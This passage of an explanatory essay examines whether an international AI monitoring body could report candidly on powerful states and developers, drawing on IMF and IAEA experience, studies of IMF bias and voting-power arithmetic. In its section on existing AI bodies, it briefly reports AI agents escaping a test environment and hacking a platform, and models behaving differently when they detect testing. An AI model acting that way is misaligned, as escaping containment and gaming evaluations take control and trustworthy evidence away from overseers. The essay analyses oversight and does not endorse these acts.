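# How an international AI monitoring body can stay candid toward the states and firms it depends on

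## What an AI monitoring body does and whom it depends on

A monitoring body is an international organisation that gathers evidence on how states or firms behave and reports what it finds. It need not have the power to punish. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) does this for economic policy and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for nuclear material. Since about 2023, politicians, researchers and some AI companies have discussed a counterpart for the most capable AI systems. Several weaker AI bodies exist, but as of December 2026 no worldwide organisation has the right to inspect an AI developer. Such an organisation would depend on the few states and companies it must judge for most of its money, much of its voting power and staff, and nearly all of its evidence. IMF and IAEA staff have faced this difficulty for decades.

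### The path of a finding

In a hypothetical case, a treaty forbids anyone to train an AI model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that computer chips perform. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes this limit. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, declares that it used 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips for about nine days. Each chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so the declared run comes to about 8 × 10²³ operations, just under the limit.

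The site's electricity records show the same chips at full load for 35 days, long enough for 3 × 10²⁴ operations. After reading the developer's logs, the inspectors accept that up to half of that time went to other work. That still leaves at least 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations for the run, which is enough evidence to say plainly that the developer broke the limit. The developer's home state is also the monitoring body's largest contributor.

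The home state can influence the finding before the report is written. Inspectors need visas, entry to the site and the logs. If the state delays the visit and the developer calls its logs a trade secret, the inspectors can no longer rule out that most of the extra 26 days went to separate experiments. The low end of their estimate then falls below the limit, and they can't prove a breach. A later reader can't detect this pressure from the report, because the inspectors are honestly cautious about thin evidence.

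Suppose instead that the logs arrive and the team leader drafts the finding. She must return to the same site next year, and some of her colleagues are on loan from the contributor's government. She writes "appears to have exceeded" rather than "exceeded". This is self-censorship, in which staff soften a finding because they expect displeasure, even though nobody has told them to.

Her draft then enters clearance, in which managers and other departments review and change a text before release. The legal office prefers "may have exceeded". The external-relations office, which is negotiating the contributor's next payment, wants the passage in an annex instead of the summary. The head of the secretariat (the body's permanent staff) signs last, and needs the contributor's support for a second term.

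The report then goes to the governing board, the smaller group of member states that supervises the secretariat and takes most decisions. The contributor sits on the board and may have more votes than other members if voting is weighted, usually by economic size or contribution. Delegates can send the report back for further technical work, or "take note" of it and do nothing more. At publication, the home state can still argue that the passage reveals commercial or military secrets. If that argument delays publication by a year, the model will have long been on the market by the time the public reads, in an annex, that its training may have exceeded a limit.

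### What candor means

Candor here means stating a finding as severely as the evidence warrants, to those who need it, whoever it concerns. This requires more than accuracy. In the invented case, the sentence "The inspectors could not exclude a breach" would be accurate but would mislead almost every reader.

Candor also differs from severity. If the developer withholds its logs and the range of the estimate includes the limit, a candid report says that the inspectors cannot determine without the logs whether the developer breached the limit, and it names the developer as the party that withheld them. A report that declared a breach anyway would be harsher but less candid.

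Independence concerns who can instruct, pay or dismiss a report's writers, while candor concerns what they write. Independent experts may soften a sentence to keep their colleagues in agreement, and officials on a government's payroll are sometimes frank about that government. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the United Nations' new AI panel has left open how it understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. They could be right even if no sentence in the panel's report is too soft.

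Independence is easier to check than candor, because much of it is set out in statutes and budgets. To judge candor, outsiders have to compare a report with the evidence behind it, which they seldom have. A partial substitute is to check for evenhandedness, which means applying the same standard and tone to members in the same circumstances, whatever their power. Outsiders can do this by comparing the report on a strong member with the report on a weak one, but a body that is equally mild to everyone would also pass this test.

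### The IMF and the IAEA

Governments founded the IMF in 1944 to keep the international monetary system stable. It has about 190 members and lends to those that run short of foreign currency. It also regularly reviews each member's economic policies, which it calls surveillance, mostly through annual "Article IV" consultations. A staff team visits the country, questions the finance ministry and the central bank, and writes a report. After clearance in Washington, the report goes to the IMF's Executive Board of 25 directors. Votes depend mainly on economic size, and the United States holds about a sixth of them, more than any other member. IMF staff therefore review the governments with the most power over the IMF every year. Outsiders can later compare what the staff wrote with what happened to those economies.

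The IAEA, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, has about 180 members. Its safeguards are inspections and analysis to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A state declares what material it holds, and inspectors then count it, fit seals and cameras, take samples and compare the results with the declaration. The secretariat reports to a Board of Governors of 35 states, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council. Inspectors can work only where they have access. In September 2026 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that it had had to withdraw its inspectors from Iran. Apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power plant in June, the agency had verified nothing on the ground in Iran for more than six months, according to Anadolu's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*.

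### The AI bodies that exist in 2026

The nearest thing to a worldwide AI monitor is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the General Assembly resolution that founded it, provides for 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, with at most two from any country or employer. An open call drew more than 2,600 applications. The Secretary-General proposed 40 names, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Two members come from the United States and two from China. The panel's co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

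The Panel may publish one summary report a year, add thematic briefs as needed, and brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. It may only synthesise and analyse existing research, and may not cover military AI or prescribe policy. The resolution gives it no right to demand documents or enter a building. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel adds that it will neither set rules nor enforce standards, and that no UN office reviews or approves its findings. Governments and foundations pay for much of its work through voluntary donations, and four of its members work mainly for large US technology firms. The General Assembly, whose member governments receive the Panel's findings, may decide in its 2027–28 session whether the Panel's terms of reference continue.

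Governments could not agree on detailed working rules for the Panel, so its members must write their own. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His side wanted a light channel through which governments could guide the Panel, and richer countries opposed any such channel. Both sides wanted to keep the large technology companies at a distance.

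So far the Panel has been candid about companies. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that, without independent testing by third parties, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". In September it published a brief on a swarm of OpenAI's agents that had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Naming a leading developer is a good sign, but a limited one, because the Panel may only synthesise existing work and so cannot send anyone to read the agents' logs.

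The International AI Safety Report is older than the UN Panel and has a different sponsor. Governments commissioned the series at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, and Bengio chairs it as well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each named an adviser, while the more than 100 contributing experts kept full discretion over the content. Like the UN Panel, they summarise evidence, and they make no specific policy recommendations.

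National AI institutes do hands-on work. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU formed a network of such bodies to share methods and run joint tests. China was not a founding member. Each institute answers to its own government, and those in Britain and the United States have relied on voluntary agreements with developers for access to unreleased models.

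None of these bodies could have produced the finding in the invented case. The two expert groups could have cited it once someone else published it. An institute could have tested the finished model with the developer's consent, but would have learned little about how many operations went into training it.

### Proposals for a body that can inspect

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed an early and well-known version of an "IAEA for AI" in *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023). They wrote that projects above some threshold of capability or computing power would need an international authority that can inspect systems, require audits and test for compliance with safety standards. They did not say who would govern it.

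Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, are far more specific. Their treaty draft of November 2025 bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. To verify compliance, the parties would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The draft also limits research, and interviews and whistleblowers would help to enforce those limits.

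A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checking under an Executive Council that governs the agreement, with the United States and China as its initial members. The drafters justify this as a reflection of where power lies and add that a small council can adapt the rules quickly. The arrangement is awkward for candor because the two governments most likely to be the subject of a serious finding would run the body that makes it. The draft partly offsets this by protecting both states' right to verify compliance by their own means, including intelligence, so each could recognize a softened report on the other. Smaller members would have no such check, and the two powers could still agree to overlook each other's breaches.

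In 2026, calls for international oversight of AI grew louder but not much more specific about inspection. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who leaves office at the end of the year, asked governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risk "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this required common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and that companies must also be held accountable, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

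The diplomat Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate for UN secretary-general, said in Lrytas' interview *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026) that the world should regulate AI as it does nuclear weapons, and that Washington and Beijing must reach an agreement. She did not propose an inspectorate. Grossi, another candidate, is sceptical, and his view carries some weight because he runs the IAEA. He doubts that anyone can govern AI in Russia, China and the United States together, and prefers to obtain minimum guarantees from leading companies, much as his agency works with the Russian nuclear firm Rosatom, according to RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026). Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called in September for slower AI development. That is a separate demand from monitoring, though rivals would find a slowdown hard to trust if nobody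 could check it.

The United States opposes global governance of AI. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026), and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council against a "drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation notes that Washington has made a narrow deal with Beijing on AI incidents, so it will accept some commitments that it negotiates directly. A worldwide inspectorate would need the United States, which has the most AI computing power, to change its mind, and Washington could set conditions on votes, access and publication before the body hired anyone.

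### Why the problem is sharper for AI

In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15%, according to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models that year, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. Private companies produced 91% of these models.

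IMF staff can develop habits and standards by assessing some 190 economies, most of which have little power over the IMF. An AI monitor would have two countries and perhaps a dozen firms to write about, and almost any important finding would concern a major contributor. It would also be harder to test whether the monitor was evenhanded, because there would be few weak members in the same circumstances to compare.

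The few companies that dominate the AI industry also hold most of the evidence about it. Economists at banks and universities can check much of what the IMF says about a large economy against public statistics, but training logs, internal test results and the models themselves belong to the developers. The Panel reports that government experts mostly see the test data that companies choose to share. The evidence is also easy to dispute because some models can recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so a manager who wants milder wording can usually give a defensible technical reason for it. Other governments could challenge the board, but the Panel finds that most of them, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

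Chips are a partial exception. ASML of the Netherlands has at least 80% of the world market for the most advanced lithography machines, as do TSMC of Taiwan for leading-edge chip production and Nvidia of the United States for chip design. A monitor could use sales and shipping records from such firms to find out how many chips a developer owns without the developer's help, but not what the chips computed during those extra 26 days.

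## How the IMF softened its findings on its largest members

Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, IMF staff reviewed the United States, the United Kingdom and the other large financial centres every year but never clearly warned that their banking systems were in danger. Some members had long suspected that the IMF was easier on powerful countries. In February 1995, according to *Evenhandedness of Surveillance*, some of its Executive Directors thought surveillance was less effective in important countries and wanted it strengthened for the larger members. After the crisis, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, which answers to the Executive Board rather than the managing director, examined why staff reports had been so mild. It published its findings in 2011 as *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis*.

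### What the evaluators found

The evaluators covered surveillance from 2004 to 2007. They interviewed member-government officials and IMF staff, surveyed the staff, read the reports from those years, and compared their findings with those of reviews from the previous 15 years, many of which had described the same weaknesses. They acknowledged that their ranking of the causes relied on judgement. Their evidence on motives is mostly what staff said after the crisis, and staff who had failed to foresee it had some reason to recall being pressured rather than making a mistake.

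The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report*, a regular publication on world markets, set out several of the risks, but the annual reports on the largest financial centres did not include that discussion. Almost half of the country-department staff who answered a related survey said they seldom or never used the publication. Meanwhile, staff praised some financial systems, and praised securitisation (bundling loans into tradable securities) for spreading risk.

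Staff and management told the evaluators that nobody had openly pressed them to change their messages on the United States. But authorities in some other large advanced economies pushed hard for milder criticism, and one economist described the closing meetings as "really just negotiation sessions on language". Teams that covered smaller economies seemed more comfortable with hard-hitting analysis.

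The evaluators nevertheless concluded that political constraints had not been a major factor in the failure, with the possible exception of self-censorship. They gave more weight to groupthink, deference towards national authorities, poor analytical methods and weak internal management. But self-censorship is a large exception, since many staff believed they could criticise the biggest shareholders only up to a point because, in words the evaluators quote, "you're owned by these governments". The crisis began in the United States, where staff reported no overt pressure, so a rule against instructing staff would have caught nothing there.

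### How staff came to censor themselves

The interviews show how an economist assigned to a large country could write a mild report without anyone telling her to. She was often new to the job. Governments complained that the IMF rotated its people too quickly, which left teams constantly catching up, and staff who covered complex financial systems said they disliked raising difficult issues on a first visit. The central bankers she met had far more economists than she did and could see confidential data on individual banks, so a doubt she couldn't support with data would have looked like ignorance, even to her. The evaluators wrote that the IMF was sometimes "in awe" of these authorities.

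Even IMF economists who were confident enough to object expected management to end up endorsing the government's view in a dispute, and that expectation prevented most disputes. Managers never had to overrule objections that economists kept to themselves, so the files would show little sign of conflict.

Governments sometimes asked the IMF to replace the head or a member of a visiting team. The evaluators found few such cases and accepted that some may have had good reasons, such as a mismatch of skills or personalities. But staff across the IMF knew about them, and the evaluators warned that replacing someone without an open explanation could deter others from disagreeing. The number of recorded interventions is therefore a poor measure of pressure, because one removal can influence hundreds of staff who were not involved, and governments rarely need to intervene where staff are already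 reluctant to disagree.

IMF economists had little career incentive to warn about a powerful member. Several senior staff members told the evaluators that strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career", while staff saw no penalty for conventional assessments that turned out to be wrong. If an economist thought there was a 40% chance of a banking crisis and warned of it, she would have quarrelled with a powerful government and her own managers for nothing if no crisis came. If she kept quiet and the crisis did come, she would share the error with nearly everyone and face no penalty. Raising her estimate to 90% would barely change her incentives, because she would still face no penalty for silence and could hope only for credit some years later if she gave a warning. An organisation that wants to hear from her has to reduce the career risk of giving warnings or penalise staff for withholding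 them.

Internal review did not fix this problem. Other departments usually commented late, when the team had already settled on its views, and the team made only minimal changes. In the invented AI case earlier, clearance weakened a strong draft, whereas the IMF's drafts before the crisis were already mild when they reached reviewers, who did little to strengthen them.

### Pressure or shared error

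Much of this could also be explained by staff writing mild reports because they believed them. Most IMF economists, like American and British officials, thought that markets would discipline banks, that securitisation had moved risk to those best able to bear it, and that crises were unlikely in advanced economies. The models these economists most respected included money and asset markets only in rudimentary form. The IMF's chief economist wrote in 2009 that, until recently, he had thought financial intermediation mattered relatively little for economic fluctuations.

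Staff also criticized the United States on some issues. They worried most about a disorderly fall of the dollar, brought on by large imbalances in world trade and lending. They gave this warning every year, so they were not simply afraid of their largest shareholder, though they may have found it easier to repeat an established criticism than to start a new one about banks.

IMF staff defended themselves in a written reply, which the IMF Independent Evaluation Office printed with its evaluation. They accepted that the IMF had failed to draw attention to the risks. But they said that the full text of the reports on the United States and Britain described many of the vulnerabilities that later mattered, and that staff had misjudged how important these were. They objected that groupthink was "as much a description as an explanation", since staff had arguably considered contrary views and wrongly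 found the mainstream evidence stronger. They added that the great majority of financial experts outside the IMF had also missed the crisis.

In their reply, staff also wrote that a lack of information on individual banks and on the largely unregulated "shadow" banking sector had severely hampered them, and that supervisors had resisted sharing what they knew. Many Executive Directors shared this concern, but the evaluators had considered this explanation and disagreed. Teams in advanced countries generally got the information they asked for, and in April 2008 the IMF estimated the financial sector's losses without any additional access to data. Staff had warned about risks in emerging markets and praised rich countries' financial systems despite having limited data.

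That last observation is the evaluators' best argument, because missing data should make economists equally cautious about every country. Instead, when data were missing, the IMF was alarmed about weaker countries and reassuring about stronger ones. But this doesn't show whether staff acted out of fear or belief, because they sincerely thought that rich countries had safer banks. Wealth, power and a good reputation went together, and any of them could have led to the gentler reports.

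The most direct way to separate the two explanations is to compare internal notes and early drafts with the published text. If warnings appear in the drafts but not in the published text, somebody held them back. If the notes and drafts contain no warnings, staff probably didn't see the danger, or had learned not to write it down. One economist who worked on a large country told the evaluators that it was hard to deliver difficult messages "even if the team had the analysis", which describes at least one case of holding back. But economists with no stake in the IMF's good relations with its members mostly made the same mistake about the banks, which favours shared error.

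Researchers can also look for cases in which power varies but the economics doesn't. A belief about banking can't explain why a country would get a better forecast when its government votes with Washington at the UN, or just before an election. Cases in which staff openly disagree with a powerful government are also revealing, because any softening then can't come from sharing its view.

Shared error and fear of speaking up can both be true explanations, and each makes the other harder to see. Where economists expect to suffer for dissent, they hear little of it from their colleagues and mistake silence for agreement. They may then sincerely believe something they would have questioned if people around them had spoken freely. The remedies differ, however. Wider recruitment and outside critics help against shared error but do little for an economist who already sees the problem and is afraid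 to mention it.

The evaluators recommended both kinds of remedy, and the Executive Board broadly agreed. According to the chairman's summary of the Board's discussion, which the IMF Independent Evaluation Office also printed, Directors wanted stronger incentives to "speak truth to power" but thought this exceedingly difficult for any international agency. In their reply, staff had said that they must at least be ready to do so in private when a public warning might set off a market panic. Private warnings may be frank, but other members can neither check them nor use them to protect themselves. Such warnings therefore fall short of candor, as defined here, whenever the danger reaches beyond the country concerned.

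The unevenness also outlasted the mistaken beliefs about banks. In *Recurring Issues from a Decade of Evaluation*, Takagi, Pedraglio and Prieur (2014) sorted more than 300 general findings from the evaluation office's first 20 reports, which covered lending and technical help as well as surveillance. They found that evenhandedness was among the five most common problems, and they described such problems as intrinsic to the IMF, with deep roots in its culture and governance. Mistaken beliefs about banks can't explain such a wide pattern, although not every finding about evenhandedness concerned large shareholders.

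### What the statistics show

Forecasts can be tested without relying on anyone's memory, because the size and direction of their errors can be measured later. Dreher, Marchesi and Vreeland (2008) compared IMF forecasts for 157 countries between 1999 and 2005 with actual outcomes. Countries that voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly received lower inflation forecasts as their elections approached. Governments welcome low inflation forecasts before an election, and no theory links inflation to UN votes.

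Some of the biases in the forecasts did not serve a shareholder. Countries that owed the IMF a great deal also received lower inflation forecasts, which suggests that the IMF was protecting the reputation of its own loans. Countries with fixed exchange rates did too, and for them a bad forecast could start a run on the currency. A country's economic size, used as a stand-in for its own power in the IMF, had no robust effect on the forecasts.

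Since 2005, IMF and World Bank staff have jointly assessed the debts of low-income countries. They forecast debt and growth, compare the debt with preset thresholds, and assign one of four ratings, from low risk to debt distress. Staff may then use their judgement to override the rating that the rules produce. Lang and Presbitero's *Room for discretion?* (2018) uses internal data on assessments from December 2006 to January 2015 to recalculate the ratings that the rules alone would have produced, and compares them with the published ones. Countries aligned with the major shareholders received better ratings than the rules implied, especially in election years. The design is strong because both ratings start from the same economic figures, so staff judgement accounts for the gap. Some of that judgement may have rested on good information that the formula ignored, but there is no obvious reason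 for such information to favour these countries in election years.

Cheng, Rosendorff and Shim (2026), in *The Geopolitics of Debt Sustainability Analysis*, extended the work to 1,013 assessments of 78 countries from 2005 to 2024. They measured each country's closeness to the United States and to China by its UN votes and the aid it received. They estimated how closeness related to the rating among countries with similar growth, debt, reserves, foreign investment and external balance.

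For each additional unit of distance from the United States, on a scale built from UN votes, a country's odds of a worse rating were about 1.8 times as high. When US aid doubled, the odds were about 15% lower. Countries closer to China tended to get worse ratings, and those that received more Chinese aid got somewhat worse ratings. A language model trained on financial text classified the tone of each summary as positive, neutral or negative. Countries further from the United States received more negative summaries, while closeness to China made no clear difference. The growth forecasts showed no consistent bias.

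These correlations could still arise without favouritism. Washington may give more aid to countries with better prospects, and a country with hidden debts may turn to Chinese lenders because others refuse. Cheng and colleagues tried to rule this out by studying a reform, approved in 2010, that raised China's share of IMF votes by 2.3 percentage points and cut the United States' share by 0.24 points. They reasoned that if voting power caused the bias, the bias should weaken after the reform.

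In the summaries, the link between distance from the United States and gloomier text shrank by about five-sixths. In the ratings, which matter more to lenders, the change was too imprecise to distinguish from no change, and the link with US aid hardly moved. The researchers read their results as largely confirming that shareholders' power drives the bias, but the ratings don't support so strong a conclusion. The timing also makes the effect of the new votes hard to isolate, because governments approved them in 2010 but they took effect only in 2016, and 2010 came just after a crisis that changed much else at the IMF. Other political scientists dispute how much influence the United States has over IMF lending.

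The studies of forecasts and debt ratings are also limited because they mostly measure favours to the friends of large shareholders, not leniency towards the shareholders themselves. The IMF and the World Bank do not write these debt assessments for the United States or China. Still, the evidence makes it fairly likely that where a technical rule leaves room for judgement, staff lean towards the interests of the largest shareholder. Cheng and colleagues found that their results best fitted an explanation in which staff have absorbed those interests, although they could not prove it. Such a bias would be hard to detect from inside, since nobody involved need feel any pressure.

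*2014 Triennial Surveillance Review* (Callaghan 2014), an outside review for the IMF, examined how staff treated different groups of members. It compared the coverage, structure, tone and candor of reports, and the number and experience of staff on country teams. Mike Callaghan, of the Lowy Institute in Australia, argued that conclusions ought to differ because countries do, so a fair test should concentrate on the decisions behind a report: how many people to send, which issues to cover, how deeply to analyse them and how to present the advice.

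By this test, Callaghan found no pervasive lack of evenhandedness, but he did find some uneven treatment. Reports on advanced economies said very little about how those governments had responded to earlier advice, so a rich country could ignore the same recommendation for years with little mention of it in the reports. Specialist departments had sharply cut the resources they gave to surveillance of emerging and low-income countries, though he acknowledged that a focus on the biggest risks might explain this. Contrary to the usual suspicion that the IMF is softer on its largest members, surveillance was less rigorous for countries that were borrowing from it, which are often among its weakest members.

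Callaghan's verdict is milder than that of 2011, but the two are compatible. Staff numbers and the coverage of topics show whether a large country gets the same effort as a small one, but not whether an economist on a well-staffed team left out a sentence. Comparisons of tone can also miss softened wording, because a program that sorts text into positive and negative may score "exceeded" and "appears to have exceeded" alike. The IMF took Callaghan's concern seriously enough to draw up principles and a complaints procedure, which it published in *Evenhandedness of Fund Surveillance* (2016).

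Amgalan, Cohen-Setton and Korinek (2026) used large language models to extract the fiscal advice from more than 5,600 Article IV reports on 194 countries, dating from 1978 to 2025. They estimated the IMF's implicit rule, meaning the advice that staff tend to give in particular economic conditions. Staff most often recommended lower deficits, although their short-term advice had come to depend more on whether an economy was in a boom or a slump. Outsiders could use such a rule to calculate whether powerful members get gentler advice than their circumstances predict. *Evenhanded surveillance?* (2026), from Austria's central bank, the Oesterreichische Nationalbank, examines the wording of the IMF's appraisals and how it relates to a country's geopolitical alignment.

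The IMF's unequal treatment of its members does not always follow voting power. In December 2025 the IMF Independent Evaluation Office reported that staff readily advised countries with external deficits to tighten their budgets, but were only somewhat more likely to advise countries with surpluses to loosen theirs. This favours surplus countries such as China and Germany, which don't need the IMF's money, rather than the United States, which has the most votes but a large external deficit.

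### The United States and China in 2026

The IMF's 2026 reviews of China and the United States, its two largest member economies, test its candor in a way the pre-crisis years could not, because its staff plainly disagreed with both governments. In the report on China, staff estimated that the currency was potentially undervalued by 12 to 21% against those of its trading partners, after adjusting for prices. They named "unwarranted industrial policy" as a source of imbalances with other countries and called for growth led by household consumption. In the report on the United States, they described the fiscal outlook as "a growing global stability risk" and tariffs as a negative shock to the country's own economy. In *The IMF's policy advice needs a louder voice* (2026), Martin Mühleisen, a former IMF official now at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, quotes both reports as proof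 that the IMF can still be candid.

The American finding is the more telling of the two because it criticizes the tariffs and deficits at the center of the largest shareholder's economic policy. Criticizing China carries little risk with Washington, which itself complains about Chinese subsidies and exports. On 25 February 2026, ahead of the full report, IMF staff issued a statement projecting US government deficits of 7–8% of GDP and debt of about 140% of GDP by 2031, according to the Jamaica Observer (2026). They recommended cuts and tax rises worth roughly 4% of GDP, most of them early on. They also asked the United States to work with its trading partners to ease trade restrictions on both sides, according to an AFP report in The Financial Express, *IMF urges US to work with partners to ease trade restrictions* (2026).

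Charles Collyns still thought the statement too soft. He had written IMF reports on the United States, read them as a US Treasury official, and later run the IMF's evaluation office. In *Is the IMF being too soft on its biggest shareholder?* (2026), published by OMFIF, a think tank for central banks and other financial institutions, he credits staff with making several unwelcome points. They said there was little room for lower interest rates. They also said the central bank's independence needed protection, which the IMF had not previously had to tell the United States.

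He objects to what staff emphasized and what they left out. They could have raised more alarm about the harm that tariffs and trade uncertainty did to other countries, and said more about the effect of US borrowing on foreign bonds and the risk that investors might struggle to absorb so much debt and set off a market crisis. They also grouped the government's turn from renewable energy to fossil fuels with measures to support "greater economic dynamism", although the government had cancelled approved investments and changed rules midway. The passages he describes present the domestic harm more clearly than the harm to other members, which an international body exists to report.

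The IMF was also lenient in the timing of its US review. Staff normally begin the review around May and finish in July. In 2025, tariffs were changing from week to week, and the IMF put off the start until the end of the year in the hope of calmer conditions. The Board discussion was scheduled for 1 April 2026, about eight months later than usual. The delay had a sensible technical reason, since forecasts made amid such turbulence would have dated quickly, but it left other governments without an annual IMF report on the United States during the months when they most needed an assessment of the tariffs.

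Collyns attributes this restraint to the IMF's conflicting aims of telling hard truths, remaining an adviser in whom governments confide, and keeping the goodwill of large countries whose votes and support it needs. Groupthink can't explain it, because the staff's own text shows that they did not share the administration's views. Collyns is an experienced insider, but his explanation is an interpretation. Without the drafts, outsiders can't tell whether anyone softened a stronger version or whether staff simply judged the risks to be smaller than he did. Staff also reported a low risk of a US debt crisis alongside the warnings, and that may well have been their honest view.

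Mühleisen is less worried about the country reports than about whether their findings reach a wider audience. He notes that none of the findings on China or the United States appeared in the managing director's speech before the spring meetings of April 2026, in the *World Economic Outlook*, or in the communiqué of the ministers who guide the IMF. He blames the clearance process, which he thinks dilutes criticism of large economies, and the weak link between country reports and global publications. To measure the problem, he proposes regular surveys asking staff whether their messages reach the Board and the public without substantive weakening. Such surveys would provide some of the evidence that was missing in 2011, but they might miss self-censorship, because economists who soften their own first drafts could truthfully answer that nobody had changed them.

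The three omissions are not equally serious. The ministers' meeting that April ended with only a chair's summary because rivalry between major shareholders prevented a joint communiqué, as the Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC chair's summary analysis Spring Meetings 2026* (2026) explains. A text that needs the consent of both Washington and Beijing was never likely to criticise either, so readers can infer little about the staff from the omission.

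The speech and the *World Economic Outlook* come from the IMF itself. Mühleisen concedes that their subject is the world economy, but US debt and China's currency are part of that subject. The Board had also already endorsed the main advice to both countries, asking the United States to address its partners' concerns about fair trade and China to scale back industrial policies that harm others. A 2012 IMF decision also requires the IMF to trace how one member's policies affect the rest.

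IMF managing director Kristalina Georgieva also published *The Managing Director's Global Policy Agenda* (2026) for the meetings. One passage divides countries into those with strong external buffers and credible policies and those without. This wording offends nobody, because each government can place itself in the better group. A finance minister in a smaller country who wanted to know which large economies the IMF considered a danger to others would have learned more from the two country reports, which far fewer people read.

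## Voting rules and the power to block a finding

The United States can veto the IMF's biggest decisions, but not what IMF staff write about the United States. Members vote on money and on changes to the IMF's constitution, while staff write country reports without a vote. Voting rules can still weaken a monitoring body's reports if governments vote on the findings themselves, or if one government can block something else the body needs, which gives staff a reason to be careful about criticizing that government.

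### Quotas and the American veto

Each IMF member has a quota that roughly reflects the size of its economy. The quota determines how much the member pays in, affects how much it can borrow, and accounts for most of its votes. Every member also receives an equal number of basic votes (IMF, 2024), which helps the smallest countries a little.

Under the International Monetary Fund's weighted voting, the United States has 16.49% of the votes, Japan 6.14%, China 6.08% and Germany 5.31% (Petróczy, 2025, *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*). The 23 countries that jointly elected one of the African directors in 2008 had 1.41% between them (Mountford, 2008, *The Formal Governance Structure of the International Monetary Fund*).

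Most IMF decisions need only a majority of the votes cast. Some financial decisions, such as the interest rate on loans, need 70% of all votes. The decisions that the IMF lists as needing 85% include changes to quotas, sales of gold, the creation of new reserve assets, the expulsion of a member and amendments to the founding treaty. The other members together hold 83.51%, so none of these can pass without the United States. Japan, China and Germany together hold 17.5% and could also block one, but only the United States can do so alone.

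The United States has let its share fall to make room for new members while protecting this veto, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026). The 2010 reform that gave China more votes could not reach the necessary majority until the US Congress approved it more than five years later, Devex reported. In December 2023, governors with 92.86% of the votes approved a further increase in quotas, according to the IMF (2023). This increase won support more easily in Washington because it left members' shares unchanged. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* recommends it to Americans partly because it preserves their veto.

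During those five years, IMF staff reviewed the US economy annually while the IMF waited for the US government to approve its main reform. No evidence shows that the wait changed the wording of any report. But staff can censor themselves without being threatened, and a government's veto over their organisation's main reform gives them an obvious reason to be tactful.

### Measuring the power of a vote

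A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. In the early Council of what is now the European Union, Luxembourg's vote could never change a result. The Banzhaf index, one of the most common measures of voting power, is based on how often a member's votes are critical. Of all the possible combinations of members voting yes, it counts those in which the proposal would pass with the member's votes but fail without them. The member's index is this count divided by the sum of all members' counts.

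Suppose that five members, A to E, hold 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 votes, and that a proposal needs 51. A is critical to 12 winning combinations, meaning that each would fall short of 51 without A's votes. For example, A and B have 65 votes together, but B has only 25 alone. B and C are each critical to 4 combinations, and D and E to 2 each. The total is 24, so A has 12/24, or 50%, of the power. B and C have 16.7% each, even though B has ten more votes than C, and D and E have 8.3% each.

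If the threshold rises to 85, the only winning combinations are all five members and the three groups of four that include both A and B, so either A or B can veto any proposal. A and B are each critical to all four combinations, and C, D and E are each critical to two, for a total of 14. This gives A and B 28.6% of the power each, and C, D and E 14.3% each.

A's index falls from 50% to 28.6% when the threshold rises from 51 to 85, even though A gains a veto. The index combines the power to get things done with the power to stop them, which the sociologist James Coleman separated in 1971. At 51, A is critical to 12 of the 14 winning combinations and can turn 12 of the 18 losing ones into winners by joining them. At 85, A is critical to every winning combination but can turn only 4 of the 28 losing ones into winners. The power to stop things is the greater threat to a monitoring body, so an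 index that combines the two can make a dangerous rule look fair.

The IMF's figures have the same quirk. Petróczy calculates that the United States has 23.26% of the power when a decision needs half the votes, well above its vote share. When a decision needs 85%, it has 2.91%, the same as Japan, China and Germany, although only the United States can block a decision alone. Petróczy suggests a threshold of about 58%, at which the United States' power would be close to its vote share. Decisions would be harder to pass than under a simple majority, because about 26% of possible combinations of members would win, compared with about half.

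### What governments vote on and what staff may say

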